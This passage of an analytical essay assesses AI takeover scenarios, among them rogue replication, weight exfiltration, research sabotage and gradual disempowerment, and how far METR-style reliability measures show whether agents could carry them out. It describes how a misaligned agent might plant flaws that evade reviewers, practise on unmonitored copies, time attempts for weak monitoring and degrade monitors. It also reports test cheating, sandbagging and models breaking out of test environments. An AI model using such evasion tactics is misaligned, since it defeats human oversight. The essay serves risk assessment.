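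*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, looks at much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. It reports that small models could already complete many of the separate steps of spreading across such devices, but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in sequence. Larger models managed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and the researchers expected small models to match them by the end of 2026. They thought a population of self-replicating models might take days to double in size and would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. Anthropic advised making systems harder to infect, but also preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). One expert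 in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning.

#### Getting out

A population of agents can absorb losses only once it exists. An agent running on one of the best closed models would first have to get the weights out of the company. This is the task in the invented example, and it tolerates few visible failures. An agent running on an open-weight model could skip this step, but these models are less capable, and the person who starts the first copy may want it to spread. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents that avoid the problem by replicating a "personality" without copying the model's weights. But if those agents ran on a model hosted by a company, the company could cut them all off at once.

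In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely over the following six months. It expected that agents would need to be much more reliable to operate while police and fraud-prevention teams were looking for them. Its most aggressive projection was a 50 percent time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, and it considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication. METR did not say what success rate would be high enough.

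AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. METR's current proposals for assessing loss of control focus on agents inside AI companies. These changes came while the measured ability to replicate was rising, so they don't show that the threat has receded. In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed a full escape as hypothetical, although AI agents had by then broken out of test environments and broken into other systems.

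### Slow sabotage of research

An agent that does research for an AI company could do harm without leaving the company's systems. It might plant small flaws in safety tests, choose misleading comparisons, or put less effort into work that would make later models easier to control. METR warned in its 2025 evaluation that undetected sabotage of this kind could make takeover risks harder to deal with later.

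The agent does not need any particular flaw to survive. Suppose it plants 1,000 flaws, reviewers fix 90 percent of them as ordinary bugs, and each flaw has a one in a thousand chance of being recognised as deliberate. About 100 flaws would remain, but the agent would have only a 37 percent chance of planting all 1,000 without any being recognised as sabotage. If it planted only 100, about 10 would remain, and it would have a 90 percent chance of going unrecognised. Sabotage therefore tolerates failure very well, but each additional flaw raises the risk of recognition, so the agent has to trade the amount of harm against that risk.

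One flaw in a program is weak evidence of intent. METR used an automated monitor to check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's test runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cases. A similar monitor flagged seven runs in a smaller set for signs of deliberate underperformance, and all seven were false alarms. Reviewers who see this many false alarms may well dismiss a real case.

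Many flaws together can be stronger evidence of sabotage than a single flaw. If 100 independent bugs had each changed the result of a safety test, and each was equally likely to make the model look safer or less safe, the chance that at least 70 made it look safer would be about 1 in 25,000. An agent that always pushes results in one direction therefore leaves a pattern, even when every flaw looks innocent. But honest mistakes can also lean one way, because people check welcome results less carefully. The pattern would justify an investigation but would not prove sabotage.

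AI companies' published risk assessments address this partly by considering what a model can access and how humans oversee it. Anthropic publishes sabotage risk reports, and METR reviewed the one for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. OpenAI told METR that it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work inside the company, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR had not independently verified these statements. Its assessment of GPT-5 had covered general sabotage, but METR left that out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to count and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

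Assurances about limited use may soon stop being true. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to a company post reported by Fortune (2026). People can closely review only a limited amount of that code. If they recognised sabotage, they could withdraw the model to stop it planting more flaws, but existing flaws would remain until someone found them.

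### Gradual loss of human influence

In some accounts, people lose control without any AI system making a hidden attempt to take it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction. People slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they really want, which is harder to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that people lose much of the resulting influence as AI replaces that work.

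The agent's reliability still matters here, but mainly because it affects how much work people hand over. Writing about AI research, METR estimated that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than 10 percent of the time it would take to write it, at least in some areas. People who check everything can therefore work at most ten times faster, even if the AI writes the code instantly. To work twenty times faster, they could check at most half. As its systems make fewer errors, a company that competes on speed has a reason to check less, even if nobody deceives it.

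People would treat most errors along the way as ordinary faults and fix them. The process involves no secret, so exposure would not end it either. A company or government might see where things were heading and still hesitate to stop alone while its competitors carried on. Anthropic has described a less orderly version, in which the rare misalignment in today's models could keep "growing more frequent but less understood ..." (quoted in Tom's Hardware).

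Christiano's essay also describes a sudden catastrophe. AI systems that have come to seek influence behave well while people can still correct them, until a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off many automation failures at once. The systems would not need to coordinate a plan in advance. A common-cause failure makes a secret plan more fragile, but in this scenario it could cause people to lose control.

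### Accidents

An accident requires no misaligned aim, because the agent's unreliability causes the harm. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported a case in which models were told in the test instructions that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

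Better reliability means fewer accidents per task, but people also give more tasks to a system that works well. If the error rate halves while use triples, the number of accidents rises by half. Most accidents lead to a repair, but a catastrophe would require an error that nobody can undo, for example in the control of weapons, or the same error by many copies at about the same time. This almost reverses the forecasting question for a misaligned agent, because the danger from accidents may be greatest while systems are reliable enough for people to trust them with such work but still fail occasionally.

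### Whether a takeover must be self-sufficient

AI systems run on chips and electricity, which people currently supply. An AI that got rid of all humans would have to run the power plants, mines, factories and repair crews that keep it going. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, is about when AI could do this. Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems so integrated with factories, mines and robots that they could keep growing their own population with no human labour. She thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct.

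Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about physical reliability. Lee notes that a robot has little economic value if it works for a week and then has to go back to the factory, and that ten years ago nobody could predict how long Waymo's self-driving software would take to go from handling 99 percent of cases to handling 99.99 percent. He also thinks restarting the semiconductor industry without its present workers might take decades, because much of their knowledge is not in any textbook. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and expects more capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

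Trial and error would be easier after a takeover than before one. With nobody left to intervene, the AI systems could make a bad batch of chips and try again, as long as they had power and working machines. The extra steps after a takeover would make the whole process much longer, but each would not need to succeed as reliably as the earlier steps. Some errors could still be impossible to recover from, such as a power failure that also stops the robots needed to repair it.

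A takeover that leaves people alive requires less of the AI systems, because once in control of a government they could have people do the physical work. Cotra and Lee imagine workers with cameras and earpieces through which an AI gives instructions. Cotra guesses that the current population of AI systems depends on tens of millions of people. That many people could strike, damage equipment or organise resistance, so an AI that relied on them would have to avoid serious failures long after it had seized power. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

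AI systems also would not have to build all this in secret. Companies are already trying to automate factories, so a misaligned AI could wait until people had done much of the work. The need for self-sufficiency may therefore delay an extinction scenario by years without making the hidden part of the attempt any harder.

### Whether the tolerant scenarios are less dangerous

To some extent, the scenarios that tolerate errors are also the ones that do less harm or leave people time to respond. The small models that might spread across TV boxes are far from able to overthrow a government, and Anthropic's warning about them concerned automated cyberattacks. A large population of rogue agents is also easier to notice than a small one, and buying computing power leaves records. As the population grows, d may rise and b may fall until R drops to 1, so growth could stop well before the population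 is large enough to threaten anyone's survival. Sabotage of safety research kills nobody directly, and a gradual loss of influence could take decades.

Speed is the weaker half of the argument. A population of AI agents that doubles every five days grows from one copy to a million in about 100 days if nothing slows it down. People would have time to notice, but they might not have time to coordinate a response across thousands of networks in many countries.

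Scenarios that tolerate errors can also make those that don't easier. In the earlier arithmetic, better monitoring cut an agent's chance of finishing from about 90 to 60 percent. An agent that weakened a company's monitoring through sabotage could reverse that change before making a riskier attempt. Copies that had spread outside the company could also survive a failed attempt inside it. An agent might therefore do its least reliable work where errors matter little, leaving fewer steps that have to go right. How likely this is depends on whether copies working on different parts share the same aim over months, and nobody has measured that.

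A slow loss of human influence could end as badly as a sudden one, because people who no longer control the economy or the armed forces may be unable to reverse it. A slow loss is less lethal only if people act while they still have that control. The table therefore compares how well each scenario tolerates errors, not how much harm it could do.

| Scenario | How many steps must go right? | Do errors look like ordinary faults? | Does one exposure end it? | Can other copies carry on? |
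|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinated seizure of power** | Every step without a substitute, many at about the same time | Sometimes during preparation, not once it begins | Usually, because it alerts governments | Only against people who are looking for them |
| **Rogue deployment inside a company** | Perhaps a hundred to start it, and then it must stay hidden every day | Often, but written plans do not | Usually, because the company controls the machines | Only until the company withdraws the model |
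| **Rogue replication** | Nearly all to get a closed model's weights out; afterwards, enough for copying to outpace shutdowns | Partly, since file transfers and AI computing jobs are common | No, unless the copies share a flaw that people can use against them | Yes |
| **Slow sabotage of research** | No particular step | Yes one at a time, less so when people compare many | It stops new flaws but leaves old ones in place | Until the company withdraws the model |
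| **Gradual loss of influence** | None, because there is no hidden attempt | Yes | No | Yes, including other companies' systems |
| **Accidents** | None, because the harm comes from a step going wrong | They are ordinary faults | Usually, if people find the cause and repair it | Copies can repeat the error until then |

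## Why a 50 percent benchmark score says little about 99 percent reliability

To copy a model's weights out of a company unnoticed, an agent would have to make very few visible mistakes. As calculated earlier, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent per action to have a 90 percent chance of getting through a hundred actions. METR publishes time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success. Estimating one at 99 percent requires extending a curve well beyond what METR's tests can support, and the result depends heavily on which curve is used. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time might complete 14-minute tasks 99 percent of the time, or it might manage only tasks of under a minute at that rate.

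### Why METR reports 50 percent

METR chose 50 percent because it is the easiest success rate to estimate, as Ord notes. A test run tells researchers most about an agent's limits when it could easily have gone either way. If they already expect the agent to pass 99 times in 100, another pass is hardly news, and they may wait a long time for a failure. With METR's curve, a run on a task that the agent passes half the time carries about 25 times as much information about where the curve lies as a run on a task that it passes 99 percent of the time. (The amount is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent.)

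Even the 50 percent horizon is imprecise. In its January note, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the set, the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 40 percent to a little over seven hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on five public tasks in machine learning research.

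In its January note, METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. It doesn't suggest that 50 percent is good enough for most work. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days in the original data. But even if the 99 percent horizon also doubled every seven months, it could be a seventieth or a thousandth as long as the 50 percent horizon.

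### The gap at 80 percent

For most models, the 50 percent horizon is roughly four to five times as long as the 80 percent horizon. METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed figures of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of five and a half. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculated ratios between 3.5 and 6.8 for a dozen OpenAI models. The commenter found no convincing trend, but the post's author saw a weak one towards higher ratios.

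The gap for any one model is uncertain, though. The later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet given earlier, 55 and 20 minutes, differ by a factor of less than three. Between the earlier and later estimates, METR enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a statistical mistake that had generally made 80 percent horizons too short. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's usual method gives a gap of about tenfold, but a simpler method that assumes every model's curve has the same steepness gives only about fivefold. The simpler method was also the best at predicting results on tasks METR had held back, so the tenfold gap may be due more to the fitting method than to the model.

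According to METR's note, strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a curve that predicts 99.9 percent success on those tasks has to become much flatter to fit the failures. A flatter curve lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent horizon. METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, although it had failed some of them. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so the 80 percent horizon is not really an independent measurement.

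Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose tasks of a certain length come in three equally common kinds, and an agent succeeds on 99 percent of the easy ones, 80 percent of the middling ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. Its success rate would be 80 percent on tasks of average difficulty but only 65 percent on tasks picked at random. The two success rates are the same at 50 percent, because the easy and hard tasks balance out. In Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80 percent horizon of about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than a minute for tasks picked at random.

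METR staff disputed this in the comments, saying that the curve already reflects most of the variation because METR fits it to all runs on tasks of a given length, hard and easy alike. Moss accepted that METR was not calculating the horizon for a task of average difficulty, but doubted that its method captured the horizon for a random one either. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models, perhaps because it relied on tasks that people had completed. For an AI model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's method gives an 80 percent horizon of about 5 minutes and METR's gives 42 minutes. The statistician's would give over 80 minutes if the doubling holds for that AI model. The estimates differ this much even though they use largely the same test results, and 80 percent success is much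 easier to measure than 99 percent.

### Why nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon

METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. An agent that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row, so a perfect score would be good evidence that it was more reliable than that. Covering just six bands would take about 1,800 tasks, but before November 2026 METR's set had 228, ranging in length from about a second to no more than 30 hours.

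The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, with far fewer than 1 percent of them broken, unfair or wrongly marked. If 2 percent were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, no agent could score above 98 percent, and METR would have to put every model's 99 percent horizon at zero. The tasks would need to be diverse enough to expose the rare failures that matter. An agent might pass 300 similar tasks and then fail on the first real job that contains something none of them tested.

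Most of the new tasks would have to be short, because current agents might reach 99 percent only on short tasks. METR says short tasks of this kind are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for. Its latest update, published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), instead added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help to place the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models, which METR's previous set could not measure reliably above 16 hours, but they do little to help measure a 99 percent horizon that may be only a few minutes long.

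Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This comes from a spline, a flexible curve that predicted results for unseen groups of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures they used. A strong agent's 99 percent horizon may lie in that range. If an agent succeeded on 99.1 percent of 2-minute tasks and 98.9 percent of 30-minute tasks, an error of a tenth of a percentage point could change its 99 percent horizon by a factor of 15.

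### Three curves through the same data

Without measurements, people estimate the 99 percent horizon by choosing a formula that fits the middle of the data and extrapolating it to 99 percent success. In each formula below, h is the 50 percent horizon, t is the human time for a task, P is the chance of success, and T is the horizon at success rate p.

In May 2025, Ord proposed the constant hazard rate described earlier. The chance of success halves with every additional h of task length, as in radioactive decay:

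P = (1/2)^(t/h)

T = h × ln p / ln 0.5

For p = 0.99, the fraction on the right is 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours therefore has a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability, divides the horizon by about ten.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. Statisticians often use this curve when the risk of failure changes over time, for example as machine parts wear out. It adds one number, k:

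P = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

T = h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, and if k is below 1, it becomes less likely. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that this was probably right and his own hypothesis of a constant hazard rate was probably wrong. Most of the values were close to 0.6 and changed little as models improved, so better models had a lower hazard rate throughout, but it fell in much the same way during a task.

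With k = 0.6, the chance of failing in the next minute is about 40 percent as high ten hours into a task as it is one hour in. If two agents have the same 50 percent horizon, the one more likely to fail early does worse on short tasks, so the 99 percent horizon of the 16-hour agent drops to about 50 seconds. This figure depends heavily on k, and with k = 0.8 it would be nearly five minutes.

The hazard rate comes from comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths, because METR did not record when agents failed within each task. A k below 1 therefore doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail per minute as they work. A mixture of easier and harder tasks, as described earlier, could also produce a k below 1, even if the hazard rate within each task were constant.

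METR uses the log-logistic curve introduced earlier, which is the same as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

T = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons means β is about 0.86. The 99 percent horizon of the 16-hour agent is then 4.6 minutes. The table shows this agent's horizons at other success rates under each of the three curves.

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Log-logistic, fivefold gap at 80% | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
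|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 19 seconds | 1 second |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 80 percent reliability and about 17 at 99 percent. Other uncertainties are small by comparison. For instance, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

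Ord compared Hamilton's fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves and reported that the Weibull's 99 percent horizon was a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. In the table it is about a sixth as long. The difference depends on the assumed steepness of the curves. A log-logistic curve whose 50 percent horizon is 3.4 times its 80 percent horizon would give Ord's factor of 20.

We can't tell from the existing data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fitted slightly better overall. When METR tested a range of curves on held-back tasks, the Weibull did about as well as most of the log-logistic versions. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's method on mathematical programming problems, and both ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of similar size. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds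 it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99 percent horizons as deeply uncertain.

An agent may also have no 99.9 percent horizon. One of METR's variants assumes that an agent fails at least 1 task in 200, however easy the task, a figure METR based loosely on research into human error. Under that assumption, the agent would never reach 99.9 percent reliability, even on tasks that take a few seconds, and the log-logistic 99 percent horizon in the table would fall from 4.6 minutes to about 2 minutes.

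#### What the curves imply for a long attempt

The ranking of the curves changes for tasks longer than the horizon. On a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, the 16-hour agent would succeed 0.1 percent of the time under a constant hazard rate, 6 percent under the Weibull and 12 percent under the log-logistic. The Weibull gives the lowest success rates of the three on short tasks, but it makes success on a month-long task about 65 times as likely as a constant hazard rate does. A forecaster who picks the Weibull because it seems cautious about 99 percent reliability should also accept its higher chance of success on very long tasks.

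The estimate also depends on whether one treats an attempt as a single task or as a chain of small ones. Suppose the attempt consists of 100 actions that would each take a person one minute. With a constant hazard rate, the agent's chance of completing them all is 93 percent either way. With the Weibull model, its chance is 84 percent if the attempt counts as one 100-minute task, but only 32 percent if one raises the success rate for one-minute tasks to the 100th power.

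The multiplication assumes that each action is a new task with its own, independent early risk of failure. That may be too pessimistic for an agent that has already shown it can handle a particular company's systems, but about right for an attempt in which each action takes place in an unfamiliar setting. METR's tests can't show which applies, because METR scores whole tasks rather than the actions within them.

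### What the average hides

Two agents can both score 50 percent for very different reasons. One might have an even chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If a plan requires five tasks, the first agent completes it about 3 percent of the time. The second completes it every time if it knows which tasks it can do and can find a plan that uses only those.

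Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models, with 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs being all passes or all failures. The figure should have been about 60 percent if a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length and every run were independent.

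However, passing every one of a few runs is weak evidence of high reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 69 percent on a task would still pass all of eight runs about once in 20 times. Selecting tasks with perfect records also favours those on which the agent was lucky. The results show that GPT-5 was much more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length, but they don't show that it was 99 percent reliable on any of them.

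An agent that could tell which obstacles it can reliably get past could choose when to act. It might learn this, without becoming more capable, by practising on an unmonitored copy of the system it wants to attack. Suppose it always gets past a third of possible obstacles, never gets past another third, and has an even chance on the rest. Before any practice, its chance of getting past a given obstacle is 50 percent. After one success in practice the chance is 83 percent, and after three in a row it is 94 percent. If the first practice run fails, the chance drops to 17 percent, and the agent can look for another route.

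A benchmark score doesn't measure this kind of self-knowledge, because researchers choose the tasks. An agent that judged its own limits poorly would gain little from being able to choose, and might do worse than its score suggests if it tended to choose plans whose difficulties it couldn't see. The copy it practised on might also differ from the real system in important ways, such as who reads the logs.

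The average also covers only certain kinds of work, mostly software. METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, an agent with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a 50 percent horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes for using visual menus and forms. An attempt that was almost entirely programming could still fail when the agent had to open an account on a website. Everyday work is less tidy than either kind of test. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 percent success, estimates based on METR's horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company.

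### Comparing agents with people

The people whose times METR used were not very reliable at long tasks either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing an agent with them directly instead of using a fixed threshold such as 50 percent. The agent's horizon would then be the task length up to which it succeeds more often than the people did.

GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for people. But human success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, so people did better than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. Measured by this crossover point, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

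Then METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5, and the new horizon jumped from 440 minutes for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to 444 billion minutes, which is over 800,000 years. The formula shows why. If a is a curve's log-odds of success (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) on a one-minute task, and b is how steeply those odds fall with the logarithm of task length, the curves cross where

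log t = (a for the agent − a for people) / (b for the agent − b for people)

The steepness was 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people, so the denominator, which is the difference between them, was only about 0.02. If the human figure had been 0.36 and everything else had stayed the same, the logarithm would have been half as large and the horizon would have been a little over a year.

The author warned against taking the 444 billion minutes literally and also tested a stronger human baseline. METR's human curve puts people's success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22 percent, which may be too low because of the payment scheme mentioned earlier. If the rate were 50 percent, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes, slightly less than the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A plausible change in how hard people tried can therefore determine whether an agent beats them at any practical task length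 or falls behind them on tasks longer than about 36 minutes.

Hamilton's fit shows the same contrast. According to Ord, k was about 0.37 for humans, well below the 0.6 typical of AI agents. With the same 50 percent horizon, people would do better than the agents on very long tasks but worse on very short ones, so their 99 percent horizon would be even shorter. Taken literally, the fit implies that a person with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take less than a second.

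Skilled professionals presumably finish long projects more often than a 22 percent success rate on 16-hour tests would imply, which suggests that the low rates partly reflect the tests. Someone working on a month-long project can ask a colleague, sleep on a problem or check a result before relying on it. A low score may not rule out an agent succeeding at a long task either.

Human reliability is still the wrong threshold when one visible failure would end the attempt. A monitoring system can detect a mistake however often people would have made the same one. The success rate the agent needs depends on the length of the chain and the chance of exposure, and it may be higher than any person could achieve. The post acknowledges that fixed thresholds are useful in such cases. The comparison with people is more informative where a company designed its defences to stop human intruders, since an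 agent that makes fewer errors than they do would probably get further.

### Tests that carry no penalty for exposure

Even a precise 99 percent horizon would measure only whether agents finish tasks, while an attempt to cause a catastrophe also requires them to go unnoticed. Errors in METR's tests have no consequences, with one partial exception. Automated checks and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR can change the score of those runs. But being caught affects only that run, and nobody watches the agent more closely in the next one.

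Computer security exercises might seem closer to a real attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One exercise has 32 steps that an agent must complete in order. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 in three of ten runs and averaged 22 across all ten, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps. The website Tokenfeed later reported that a newer version of the model had completed the exercise in six of ten runs.

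If every step were equally hard, three successes in ten runs would mean a success rate of about 96 percent per step, and six in ten would mean about 98 percent. These figures are rough because, with only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true completion rate of about 7 to 65 percent. Even if the model had completed all ten runs, that would not be enough to show 99 percent reliability.

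The network in this exercise had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Suppose that in a defended network each step also carried a 3 percent risk of exposure, independent of whether the agent could complete it. The agent that finished 30 percent of the time in the undefended network would then finish unnoticed about 11 percent of the time. With a 10 percent risk per step, it would do so only 1 percent of the time.

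An agent in a defended network might also act differently. It might move more slowly and avoid conspicuous actions, which would lower its risk of exposure but could make some steps harder. Or it might not know which actions are conspicuous, because its tests never required it to know. The score from an undefended network doesn't show which of these would happen. A test of exposure would need defenders who respond, and each run would have to end when they recognised the attack. To be reasonably confident that an agent exposes itself in less than 1 percent of attempts, researchers would have to see about 300 attempts without a single exposure, for the same reason that METR would need 300 tasks per band.

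### Why a 50 percent score may understate the danger

Most of the problems so far make a high 50 percent score less alarming than it looks. But the score could also understate how dangerous an agent is, because the agent may be able to try again, use more computing power or wait for a better opportunity.

If an agent has a 50 percent chance on each try and its failures all go unnoticed, seven independent tries give it a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With the mixture of obstacles used above, a third of which always stop the agent, seven tries raise its chance from 50 percent to only 66 percent. Trying different routes helps more than repeating one. If the agent can find four routes to the same end, and its chances on them are unrelated, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one is passable. A benchmark task usually has a single goal in a closed environment, so its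 score doesn't show how many other routes an agent could find in a real company.

More computing power can also raise the success rate. METR limits the time and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each run, and checks that the limit was high enough. Computing reported that Claude Mythos Preview did better in the AISI exercises when it had more computing resources. A score therefore depends partly on how much computing power the model was given. A misaligned agent might use far more on one attempt than a laboratory uses on one of a thousand test runs, for example by working out several versions of each action and comparing them before acting. Unlike repeated tries at a defended obstacle, this extra thinking need not touch the target system. Inside an AI company, though, someone would have to pay for the computing, and a large unexplained bill could expose the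 agent.

Waiting for a better opportunity can raise an agent's chance of success more than any gain in skill. Suppose a company's monitoring would catch an attempt 99 percent of the time on an ordinary day, but only half the time on the one day a month when engineers take part of the system down for maintenance. An agent that made its attempt on a random day would escape notice less than 3 percent of the time, compared with half the time for one that recognised the maintenance day and waited for it. The wait might last several weeks, though, and the company might replace the agent before it ended.

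## How reliability changes as models become more capable

A misaligned agent that cannot carry out a catastrophic attempt under monitoring today might succeed once its developer trains a better model, so the danger depends partly on how fast reliability improves. Newer models succeed more often on tasks of any given length, break fewer explicit rules and estimate their average success rate more accurately. But they are not much more likely than older models to get the same result each time they repeat a task, and they do far worse in everyday work than in tests that a program can grade.

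### Horizons at 50 and 80 percent success

If the 50 and 80 percent horizons double at the same pace, the ratio between them and the steepness of METR's curve stay the same, so the 99 percent horizon grows by the same factor. The 50 and 80 percent horizons doubled at almost exactly the same pace in METR's original data. Hamilton's finding that k stays near 0.6 as models improve also implies that the horizons grow at the same rate.

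An agent fails short tasks much less often when all its horizons grow in parallel. Suppose an agent fails 4 percent of ten-minute tasks, and its successor's horizons are all ten times as long. The successor would fail about 0.4 percent of those tasks if the hazard rate is constant, 0.6 percent under the log-logistic curve with a fivefold gap, and 1 percent under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

Horizons have recently grown tenfold in about a year. METR calculated that they have doubled every 109 days since 2024 on its first set of tasks and every 89 days on its revised set, compared with about every seven months over the longer period. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

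Growth in time horizons had not slowed by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update by Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is near the top of the range Cotra had forecast in January for the end of the year, which had a median of 24 hours and a one in five chance of more than 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12 hours literally because the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

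It is harder to tell whether the 80 percent horizon has kept up. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20, as tdo noted. For Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon is either five or ten times as long as the 80 percent horizon, depending on METR's fitting method. With METR's curve, a fivefold gap would put the model's 99 percent horizon at about three and a half minutes, roughly seven times GPT-5's 29 seconds. A tenfold gap would put it at 21 seconds, shorter than GPT-5's, so the test results don't establish whether the 99 percent horizon has improved since GPT-5.

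The forum comment *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* calls the evidence for a systematically widening gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons weak. The estimate of a fivefold gap also comes from the method that best predicted held-back results, so a steady gap seems somewhat more likely than a widening one. If the gap is still about fivefold, a model with a 50 percent horizon of a 40-hour working week would have an 80 percent horizon of about eight hours.

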